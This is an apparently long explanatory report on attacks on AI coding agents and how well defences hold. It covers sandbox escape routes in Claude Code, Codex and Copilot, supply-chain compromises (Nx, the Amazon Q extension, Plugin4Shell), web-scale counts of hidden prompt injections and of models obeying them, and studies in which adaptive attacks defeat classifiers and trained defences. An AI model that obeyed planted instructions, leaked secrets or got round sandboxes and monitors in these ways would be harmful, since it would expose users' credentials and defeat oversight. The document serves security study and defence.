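Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do MCP servers on the user's computer. The sandbox in Copilot's command-line program also covers local MCP servers by default. In an attack like agentjacking, the false error report would still reach the model, and the sandbox could only restrict the command that followed.

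All three products also have ways for a command to leave the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command in Claude Code, the model may try to run it again without restrictions. If the user has a rule that allows the command, that rule also approves the second attempt, so the command runs without the sandbox or a prompt. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, running a command outside the sandbox in Copilot also exposes the real secrets behind the placeholders. Companies can turn off these retries in both Claude Code and Copilot.

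If its sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without one. Companies that depend on the sandbox should choose the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. In the same situation, Copilot's desktop app reports an error and does not run the command.

### One unwanted command under each control

Suppose a false error report leads Codex to request a command that looks like one of the project's routine test runs but would read a cloud access key stored outside the project and send it to an unfamiliar server. If the company has turned on Codex's activity logs, which are off by default, they record whether each tool call was approved, whether a person or a setting made that decision, and whether the call succeeded, with a short extract of its output.

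| Control | What happens | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, without a sandbox | If the developer declines, nothing runs. If she approves, the key leaves. | Her decision and, if she approved, the result |
| A rule that allows the project's tests outside the sandbox | The command runs without a prompt and the key leaves. | Approval by a setting, and an apparently normal result |
| Sandbox with the network off | The command runs and may read the key, but cannot send it. | The result, possibly with a connection error |
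| The same sandbox, with the key file blocked | The command can neither read nor send the key. | The result, possibly with an error about the file |

The log is least helpful when the filter lets the command through, because it would show a permitted test run that succeeded, much like hundreds of others. The sandbox is more likely to produce a visible error, though a hostile script could hide it by reporting success. A separate record of blocked connections would be more dependable, because the script cannot edit it. Anthropic lets companies connect their own proxy to Claude Code's sandbox to keep such a record.

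GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers behind a firewall. By default, the firewall allows connections only to GitHub's own services and a recommended list of sites, mostly for downloading software. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where colleagues review the agent's proposed changes. The warning names the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so reviewers can see the attempt without a separate logging system. The firewall does not cover MCP servers, and GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

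In the sandboxed version of the example, Codex may respond to the blocked command by asking the developer for permission to run the test with network access. This prompt is more informative than the original one, since she may wonder why a routine test needs the internet. But if she approves it out of habit, the test can still send out the key. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises developers who notice unexpected behaviour to stop the agent, check which actions have already completed, and replace any exposed credentials. Neither stopping the agent nor clearing saved approvals reverses a completed command or cancels a stolen key.

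### The cost in interrupted work

Users may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because commands that stay within its limits do not need individual approval. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, a figure from October 2025 that TrueFoundry repeats. However, Anthropic has not made the sandbox the default and calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

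Some common tools do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs software in isolated packages, is incompatible with it, and most database programs cannot connect from within it. On macOS, uploading code through one widely used type of connection also fails. Users can exempt these tools, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access, so a broad exemption for Docker may restore much of the access the sandbox removed. Anthropic recommends keeping the command in the sandbox and allowing access to one more folder or site when that is enough.

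Automated review interrupts people least, but it depends on a model's judgement. Anthropic reports that companies using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes per user. Part of that difference may arise because the users who adopted it were already more productive. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may differ in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

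The controls work best in combination, with routine work done inside the sandbox and review kept for requests to go beyond it. OpenAI runs Codex this way internally, requiring the sandbox, allowing expected sites, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many requests for harmless actions to adjust the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Developers who see fewer prompts have a better chance of noticing one that would send their keys to a stranger.

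## Tampered packages and plugins that reach AI coding tools

Other software on a computer can start a coding agent installed there. In August 2025 an attacker exploited this by publishing altered releases of Nx, a tool for building and testing large software projects. When a developer installed one of these releases, a script used AI command-line tools already on the computer to help find passwords and keys. The script ran with the developer's permissions, so the attacker did not have to trick an agent into running a command.

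### The Nx compromise by stages

Developers download Nx from npm, the registry that later carried the altered release of Cline. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the main package had 5.7 million downloads a week, and the affected packages together had more than 15 million.

The attack began in Nx's build pipeline, where a newly added job contained a flaw. The flaw let an attacker inject code and steal an npm token, according to an entry from Google's open-source security team reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. This step needed no AI agent. Adnan Khan, who reported Cline's weakness a few months later, had publicly warned about the job two days before the theft. Safety writes that the Nx developers did not understand the threat.

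Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* gives the times of the later events, in UTC.

| Date and time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Khan warns about the vulnerable job | Safety |
| 24 August | The attacker uses it to steal an npm token | Safety |
| 26 August, 22:32 | The attacker starts publishing altered releases | Kaspersky |
| 27 August, 00:37 | The attacker stops publishing | Kaspersky |
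| About 02:40 | npm removes the altered releases | Kaspersky |
| About 03:40 | The Nx developers revoke the stolen token | Kaspersky |
| 09:05 | GitHub hides the repositories that contain stolen data | Kaspersky |

Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx* lists eight altered versions of the main Nx package, four from major version 20 and four from 21, so projects still on version 20 were exposed too. The attacker also altered several of its supporting packages.

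The malware was an install script, which npm still ran automatically at that time.

The altered versions were available for about four hours. At the usual rate, people and automated jobs would have downloaded Nx about 140,000 times in that period, but many of those downloads would have been of older, unaltered versions. The download figures are therefore a poor measure of the number of victims.

### What the AI tools contributed

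The script's targets included cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). In the first phase of the attack, the script used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to find out what was on the computer and where. A language model suits this task because it can guess from a file's name or contents whether the file holds a secret, so the attacker does not have to list every location in advance.

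Approval prompts offer little protection against this use of an agent, because they are designed for a developer who started the session and is reading the screen. A program that starts an agent can choose its settings, including any mode that skips the prompts. A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have contained the script either, because the script ran outside it.

The AI tools helped the attacker, but the theft did not depend on them. The summary in GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) attributes the search, the collection of credentials and their publication to the malicious code, without mentioning AI. If the model had refused, the search would have found less, but the script could still have taken tokens on its own. Even developers with no AI tools installed had to treat their computers as compromised. The blog article *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) calls the incident "AI-weaponized"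 in its subtitle, but the term describes one part of the search better than the whole attack.

### Public repositories in the victims' accounts

The malware created a public GitHub repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the stolen data there. The destination would have looked normal, since developers regularly send files to GitHub.

The repositories were easy to find because they were public and their names all began with "s1ngularity-repository". The shared name helped GitHub locate them, but it also helped any other thief who wanted the data. Some may have been open for more than ten hours before GitHub hid them. Kaspersky reports that thousands appeared, though this is not an exact count of victims because one account could have installed the altered package more than once.

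Hiding the repositories also made it harder for victims to discover what had happened. Mondoo's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, a copy of the official advisory, warns that GitHub may have deleted a victim's repository. An empty list of repositories therefore does not show that an account is safe, and the advisory tells users to check their account's audit log, which records the creation of each repository.

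The malware also left traces on the computer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39354* advises treating a computer as compromised if the system's temporary folder contains a file called inventory.txt. Snyk's *Embeded Malicious Code Affecting nx package* describes a command, added to the shell's start-up files, that tried to shut the computer down whenever the user opened a new terminal. Snyk thinks this was partly meant to cover the attacker's tracks, but repeated shutdowns are more likely to make the owner look for the cause.

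Removing the package did not cancel the stolen credentials. The advisory tells users to replace their GitHub and npm credentials and anything stored in environment variables, the settings a computer passes to the programs it runs. On 29 August, two days after GitHub hid the repositories, Wiz added details of a second phase of the attack.

*The s1ngularity npm Attack* states that 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked "months after initial containment", and that they enabled Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected more than 500 other packages. The timing cannot be right, because the article appeared on 4 October, less than six weeks after the attack. The percentage also needs a better source.

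### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q's extension

A month before the Nx attack, an outsider put instructions for an agent into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The assistant is available as a VS Code extension and as a command-line agent. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the attacker submitted a change to the extension's public repository intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

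According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add the code to the repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. A token without write access to the source code would have stopped the attack, as would a review of the changes before release.

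The instructions had no effect because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. AWS describes the code as "unsuccessful in executing", which could suggest that none of it ran. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains more precisely that the code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line agent. The incident therefore provides no evidence about whether the model would have refused the instructions.

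The code in Amazon Q's extension relied on the agent to do the damage, so the attack failed when the call to the agent failed. The Nx script, by contrast, could steal tokens even if the AI tools did nothing.

AWS also changed its account of the incident. On 23 July it wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected any end users. On 25 July it revised the bulletin to say that customers had received the malicious code, which was still on their computers, but that the code had done no harm.

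AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. It told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including other developers' modified versions. It also published the file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Even a small change to the contents produces a different hash, but renaming the file does not, so an administrator can use the hash to recognise version 1.84.0 under another name.

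### What pinning to a version promises

Pinning software means specifying the exact version a computer may install. A project that had pinned Nx to an earlier version would not have automatically updated to an altered one. The chosen version could itself be unsafe, so someone has to review it before pinning it.

Pinning a plugin to a version number is weak protection if the publisher can replace the code behind that number. A commit hash is a stronger pin. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, identifies each commit, or saved state of a project, by a 40-character hash. GitHub's *CLI plugin reference* recommends pinning plugins to such a hash so that installations are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", meaning later changes to the repository's history or labels.

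A plugin can give a coding agent written instructions for a task or a connection to an MCP server, for example. Users find plugins through a marketplace, which Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* describes as a catalog with version tracking and automatic updates. The catalog may only record where to get a plugin, while the code stays in a repository that someone else controls. Pinning the plugin to a fixed version is supposed to protect users if that person later turns hostile or loses control of the account.

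### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

In September 2026 the security company AIR announced that four coding agents did not fully enforce these pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. In an article for The Next Web, also titled *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check what they received. The owner of the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

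The agent does not check which commit it has downloaded. It should compare the commit in the plugin's folder with the pinned one and stop if they differ. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix.

An attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) mentions that this could come through a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account or a change of repository ownership. AIR had previously reported that 925 skills, a type of agent add-on, were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents by its count.

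AIR calls the flaw zero-click because an agent can install a plugin's new code without any action by the user. For example, Copilot's command-line program updates plugins from its built-in marketplace when a session starts in a folder the user trusts. Users can turn off these updates, and updates from marketplaces they added themselves are off by default. Updating less often reduces the chances of receiving altered code, but the agent still does not check the code it downloads.

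Careful review by a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem. Reviewers may approve a safe version and record the correct pin, but the agent enforces that pin on the user's computer, so the vendors had to change the agents.

| Agent | Patch status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June 2026; release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
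| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Status on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google does not plan a fix | Google is retiring the product for most users |

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Google confirmed its decision on 4 August, after moving consumer users to Antigravity CLI. For anyone who still uses Gemini CLI with plugins, a pin does not guarantee that the code stays unchanged.

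An administrator could easily have missed the two fixes. On 18 September The Hacker News reported that the flaw had no CVE number and that none of the vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found none later that month either. Many companies search for vulnerable software by CVE number, and that search would not have flagged an old version of Claude Code for this flaw, so administrators have to check version numbers directly.

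Some of AIR's claims go further than its evidence. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but the attack on Amazon Q's extension happened more than a year earlier. Its figure of "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not victims. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says were not affected. The technical finding is well supported, since OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes a change that verifies the versions of downloaded plugins.

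Digital Matters advises companies to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to. In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot customisations to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This leaves fewer routes to watch but makes plugin integrity more important. A company that turns the setting on should find out whether Copilot now verifies plugin pins.

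### Attackers with code and attackers with only text

In the Nx attack, the attacker already had a program running on the developer's computer and used the agent to search it. The altered Amazon Q extension worked similarly, and a Plugin4Shell attack would also deliver code. An attacker who can only write a bug report or an email has no program on the victim's computer and depends on the agent to run one.

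An attacker who can supply only text has a harder task. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin from AWS, describes flaws that the blog Embrace The Red had found in two of the company's coding tools. The attack required an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, and it relied on commands that could run without the user's approval. Defenders had several chances to intervene, because the user could avoid the file, the model could refuse the instructions in it, and the software could ask before running the command.

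Those controls come too late when the attacker's code is already running. The useful ones come earlier: securing the publisher's tokens, checking new releases and setting rules for install scripts. Keeping valuable credentials off the developer's computer helps against both kinds of attacker. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. That is sound advice, but it would not have stopped the Nx script from reading files on its own.

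The attacks also leave different records. The table shows what an investigator could expect if the relevant logs exist.

| Attack | Install log | Process record | Account activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | An altered version of Nx | The install script starts an AI tool | A new public repository |
| Amazon Q extension | Version 1.84.0 | The extension tries to call the command-line agent and fails | No deletions |
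| Plugin4Shell | The expected plugin and pin | The agent loads the plugin, which may start other programs | Any use of the developer's accounts by the plugin |
| Planted text only | Possibly nothing new | The agent runs an unexpected command | Any use of the developer's accounts by that command |

The most useful detail in the process record is which program started which. A developer normally starts an agent from a terminal or code editor. In the Nx attack, a package installation started it, which is unusual enough to justify an alert. Companies that run agents from their own scripts would need to exempt those scripts. In attacks that use planted text, the developer starts the agent as usual and the suspicious command comes later.

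An investigator who reads only the agent's history can mistake malware's instructions for the developer's. If an attacker planted text for the agent to read, the hostile instructions should appear in the history as part of a file, web page or message. When malware starts the agent, its instructions take the place of the user's request, so the developer might seem to have asked the agent to search for passwords. The process record would show that the request came from an install script.

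The install log is of little use in investigating Plugin4Shell, because it would show the version that the company had approved. Copilot's command for listing plugins does not help much either. According to GitHub, its detailed output includes each plugin's name, source and sometimes its version, but not the hash of the installed code. An investigator would have to compare the files on the computer with the version that the company reviewed. If they differ, the investigator would then need to find out what the plugin could access, starting with the developer's tokens.

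## Hidden instructions on the public web and how often models obey them

An attacker who can supply only text can put instructions on a public web page and wait for agents to read them. Researchers can search public pages for such instructions, but not other people's email. Two large searches from 2026 used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Both found many instructions aimed at AI systems, but very few meant to steal data.

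### Google's search of Common Crawl

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google described a search of several monthly snapshots from the archive, which hold two to three billion pages each. It had three steps:

1. Software looked for phrases common in prompt injections, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions.
2. Google's model Gemini judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the document around it.
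3. People reviewed the results.

The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were false positives. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injected text to explain it, and a phrase search matches these quotations as well as real attempts. The wording can be identical, so distinguishing them requires checking the rest of the page.

| Category | What the text tried to do |
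|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Change the tone of an assistant's replies |
| Helpful guidance | Add relevant context to AI summaries of the page |
| Search engine optimisation | Get assistants to recommend one business over others |
| Deterring AI agents | Turn agents away, or send them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Malicious: data theft | Get private data out of the agent |
| Malicious: destruction | Delete the files on the user's computer |

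Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and its example came from a site owner running an experiment. It also gave an example of a destructive attempt, which it considered unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google did not publish the number of cases in either month, so the rise could represent a few dozen pages or many thousands. It expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

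The search also left out much of what agents read. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google had seen prompt injections there too, but left them for a separate study.

### A count across 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common hidden instructions are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 telltale phrases. The pages came from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and made up about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. The researchers added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers. These records were not a random sample, because the researchers had retrieved only ones that contained a telltale phrase.

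The search produced 31,206 matches, and the researchers confirmed 15,387 of them as instructions to an AI system. These included all 7,887 matches in response headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. The researchers accepted those without individual review because they thought such phrases were unlikely to appear there by accident. They confirmed about a third of the other 23,319 matches. The typical false positives were tutorials, documentation, source code and news about prompt injection.

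*Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (trackr.live, 2026) points out that only the Common Crawl part can support an estimate of frequency. In that part, 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million, contained a confirmed instruction. They came from just 285 hosts, because some sites repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

The table shows the purposes that the researchers assigned to all 15,387 instructions. Some instructions had more than one.

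| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen of the hidden instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, aimed at theft. Nine of these asked for the model's system prompt, and four asked for secrets such as access keys. Another 157, on 24 hosts, tried to get a command run, which the researchers counted as disruption.

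About 78% of the instructions were in content controlled by the site's operator. Owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages probably wrote many of them. But instructions added by an intruder would fall into the same group, because they were classified by where they appeared, not by who wrote them.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, source code comments and descriptions meant for search engines. Another 18% were in the displayed part but hidden, for example with tiny type or text the same colour as the background. The researchers could confirm only 1.5% as visible to a human reader.

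Censys and Shodan may have raised the 70% figure, since their records could contain an unusual number of headers. Even if every instruction from those two services was in an undisplayed part, at least 62% of those from Common Crawl would be too. An employee who checks a page by opening it in a browser would miss nearly all such text. Hidden placement does not prove bad intent, because a notice meant for software does not need to appear on screen.

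Of the pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

### How often the models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obey these instructions. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, along with one page containing each, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read all the answers and counted a model as obeying if it followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

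| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Small models were clearly the most susceptible. The other three groups obeyed too rarely for the test to rank them.

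The format of the page mattered as well.

| Format | Obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed hidden instructions most often, 8% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues explain that converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so a planted instruction looks like part of the article. Developers often convert pages this way because plain text is shorter and cheaper to process.

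HTML and raw responses were sometimes too long for a model to handle, so they seemed safer partly because models failed to answer. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below plain text. This correction is incomplete because small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey. Converting a page to text normally discards headers and comments, so in some trials the model may never have received the instruction. The plain-text rate may therefore also be too low.

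Closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of trials and small models did so in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an injection but followed it anyway.

These rates describe text that people had left on websites, most of it crude and probably never tested on a model. An attacker who keeps revising a message can succeed far more often. The final ShadowLeak email, for example, worked in half of OpenAI's tests. The trials also involved no tools or private data, so a model could count as having obeyed just by answering in German. Khodayari and colleagues warn that agents with longer tasks could be more or less susceptible. The only closed models tested were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, so the results provide little evidence about the Claude and Gemini models that many agents use.

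### Counts from autumn 2026

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined only the response headers of 217 million pages from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Andrews works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but nearly all of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as an MCP server. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those did so as a prank.

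Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the headers of about 1,640 hosts, but at least 1,355 of those hosts must have come from the preselected Censys and Shodan records, because the Common Crawl part had only 285 affected hosts.

Two other searches covered llms.txt, a file in which a website can describe itself to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports injections in "a few" of 584,107 files. In October, Signals Corps found two injection attempts in the files of 113,457 sites. None of these counts repeats an earlier one with the same method, so they do not show whether the increase that Google saw has continued, but they suggest that injections remain rare in the places searched.

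Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, using headers that contained instructions. The models detected the headers but did not follow the instructions by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the header instructions in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests a practical risk because developers often ask agents to follow installation guides on web pages.

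TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes llms.txt files on 120 domains that contained unclaimed references, which criminals could exploit to get agents to install malware. A search for orders to ignore earlier instructions would not find these files, because the attack doesn't need such a phrase.

### From planted text to stolen data

A web crawl can find planted instructions, but it cannot show whether an agent read and obeyed them, or whether that agent met Willison's three conditions for data theft. Some of this text may never be read. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 97% of llms.txt files were never requested.

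Multiplying the share of affected pages by the share of trials in which models obeyed would not give a rate of data theft, because agents do not visit pages at random and most of the instructions in the trials did not ask for data.

Other findings suggest that some people who write injections have more serious aims than those in Google's examples. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment and was addressed to agents that can spend money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both this report and Google's. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, another security company, had found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These cases show an intent to defraud, but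 trackr.live notes that Forcepoint did not establish that any agent had obeyed or that any payment went through.

Kaleli, Farooqi and colleagues (2026), of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examined injections in the company's monitoring data. According to trackr.live's summary, 85% of the methods they saw for bypassing a model's safeguards relied on social engineering, such as a false security notice or a claim of authority. Searches for known phrases are likely to miss the more carefully written examples. Some of the injections targeted AI systems that check advertisements, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed system.

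The attacks most relevant to data theft would rarely appear in a web crawl. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak began with emails, and the attacks on Salesforce's agents began with enquiry forms whose contents are not public. The issue title planted in Cline's repository was public for only about five minutes, so a monthly snapshot would almost certainly have missed it. An attacker who writes to one company can also choose a target whose agent has valuable access, while an attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for whichever agent visits.

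A website can also show an agent different text from what it shows a crawler. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Some servers therefore already make the distinction such an attack would need, though this does not mean they served hostile text to agents. To measure how often theft succeeds, researchers would need records of what agents read and what they then sent, which only the agents' providers and the companies using them are likely to have.

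## How well detectors and model training resist injected instructions

Models rarely obeyed the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on public websites, but a serious attacker improves a message that fails and tries again. In October 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences against this kind of attacker and broke all twelve, with attack success rates above 90% for most. Models have since become harder to deceive, though how much harder depends a good deal on how many attempts the tester allows.

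### Three kinds of defence

A classifier, like the one that missed EchoLeak's email, screens text before the model reads it. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the task. Several widely used classifiers are small language models trained on both harmless text and known attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail.

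Developers can also train the main model to ignore planted instructions by giving it many tasks whose data contains them. StruQ, a published method, adds a special separator between the request and the data so that the model can learn to treat them differently. Training adds no extra program to run, but developers have to repeat it whenever they change the underlying model.

Other defences examine the tool call that the model proposes. MELON, from 2025, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral one the second time. If the model proposes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it, since the user's request was missing from the second run. Claude Code's auto mode instead judges proposed actions by their likely harm.

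### AgentDojo, the common test

Researchers usually compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works for a user in simulated accounts whose data contains hostile text. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 629 security tests and 97 user tasks, which cover office work, banking, travel booking and the chat program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's, so the benchmark has apparently grown.

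In a typical test, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. When the agent stops, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the team leader received the summary and whether the agent sent the calendar to the server. The scores are fairly dependable because no model has to judge the result.

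Three numbers come out of this:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes with hostile text in the data.
- Attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

An attack success rate means little without the utility figures, because an agent that refused every request would never leak anything. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) therefore divides the attack success rate by the utility under attack. A result of 3% means three successful attacks for every hundred tasks completed.

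AgentDojo's main weakness is that its built-in attacks are fixed and, according to its developers, relatively simple. Designers can keep adjusting a defence until those attacks fail. The benchmark also missed most of the attack routes that Isbarov and colleagues got to work on real GitHub jobs.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue for testing defences against attackers who know about them and have plenty of time. Several of the researchers work for the model vendors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

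For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to succeed. Some attacks came from programs that revised hostile text according to how the system responded. Others came from a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, where contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. For defences tested on AgentDojo, the researchers used 80 of its cases and left out the banking tasks, which they considered less realistic.

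Ten of the twelve defences deal with prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to whether the model should trust it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
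| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a simple task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares tool calls from two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. They failed at rates between 96% and 100%.

Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. The defences were fitted to a short list of particular attacks.

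Classifiers also struggle because many of the successful injections, like EchoLeak's email, looked like routine office notes. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Classifiers are easy to install, and the researchers still consider them useful against careless or opportunistic attackers.

The test favoured the attackers because the automated attacks on the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not normally see. The researchers also tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not measure how much work it took. A rate of 95% in this study therefore does not predict what would happen to a company's mailbox. The figures also cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

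The competition results are harder to attribute to special access, because the contestants beat every challenge with only limited feedback. On a subset of challenges that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. Most individual contestants may well have failed often, but a company with a public email address can be attacked by anyone, including the most skilled.

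### How much the wording matters

*The Framing Gap* measured how much wording alone affects whether an attack succeeds. In each trial, an agent holding a dummy secret read a hostile web page. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten openly worded kinds of attack. When the researchers reworded one kind in eight ways, the model leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials, including every trial of two of the wordings. Five of the six models tested showed the same gap, though four of the six were small open models.

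The researchers then wrote five paraphrases of one successful attack. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried two of them would succeed at least once about 82% of the time, and one who tried three, 96%. Inventing a new attack was far harder than adapting one that already worked. Thirteen attacks written from scratch around new ideas all failed, in 130 trials.

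A model trained with SecAlign, a published method, still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. Instructing GPT-4o never to disclose the secret in any form cut its leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but replacing that general ban with a list of specific behaviours raised the rate to 48.8%.

A separate model used only to detect injections caught every reworded attack without a false alarm. That looks much better than the classifiers in the 2025 study, but nobody had written these attacks to evade the detector. A list of permitted destinations also stopped every leak, without having to recognise anything about the text.

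### What the vendors report

Vendors publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Some cards now include success rates for prompt injection. Vendors have also begun to support public contests like the one in the 2025 study. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large contest of this kind, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI bodies in Britain and the United States.

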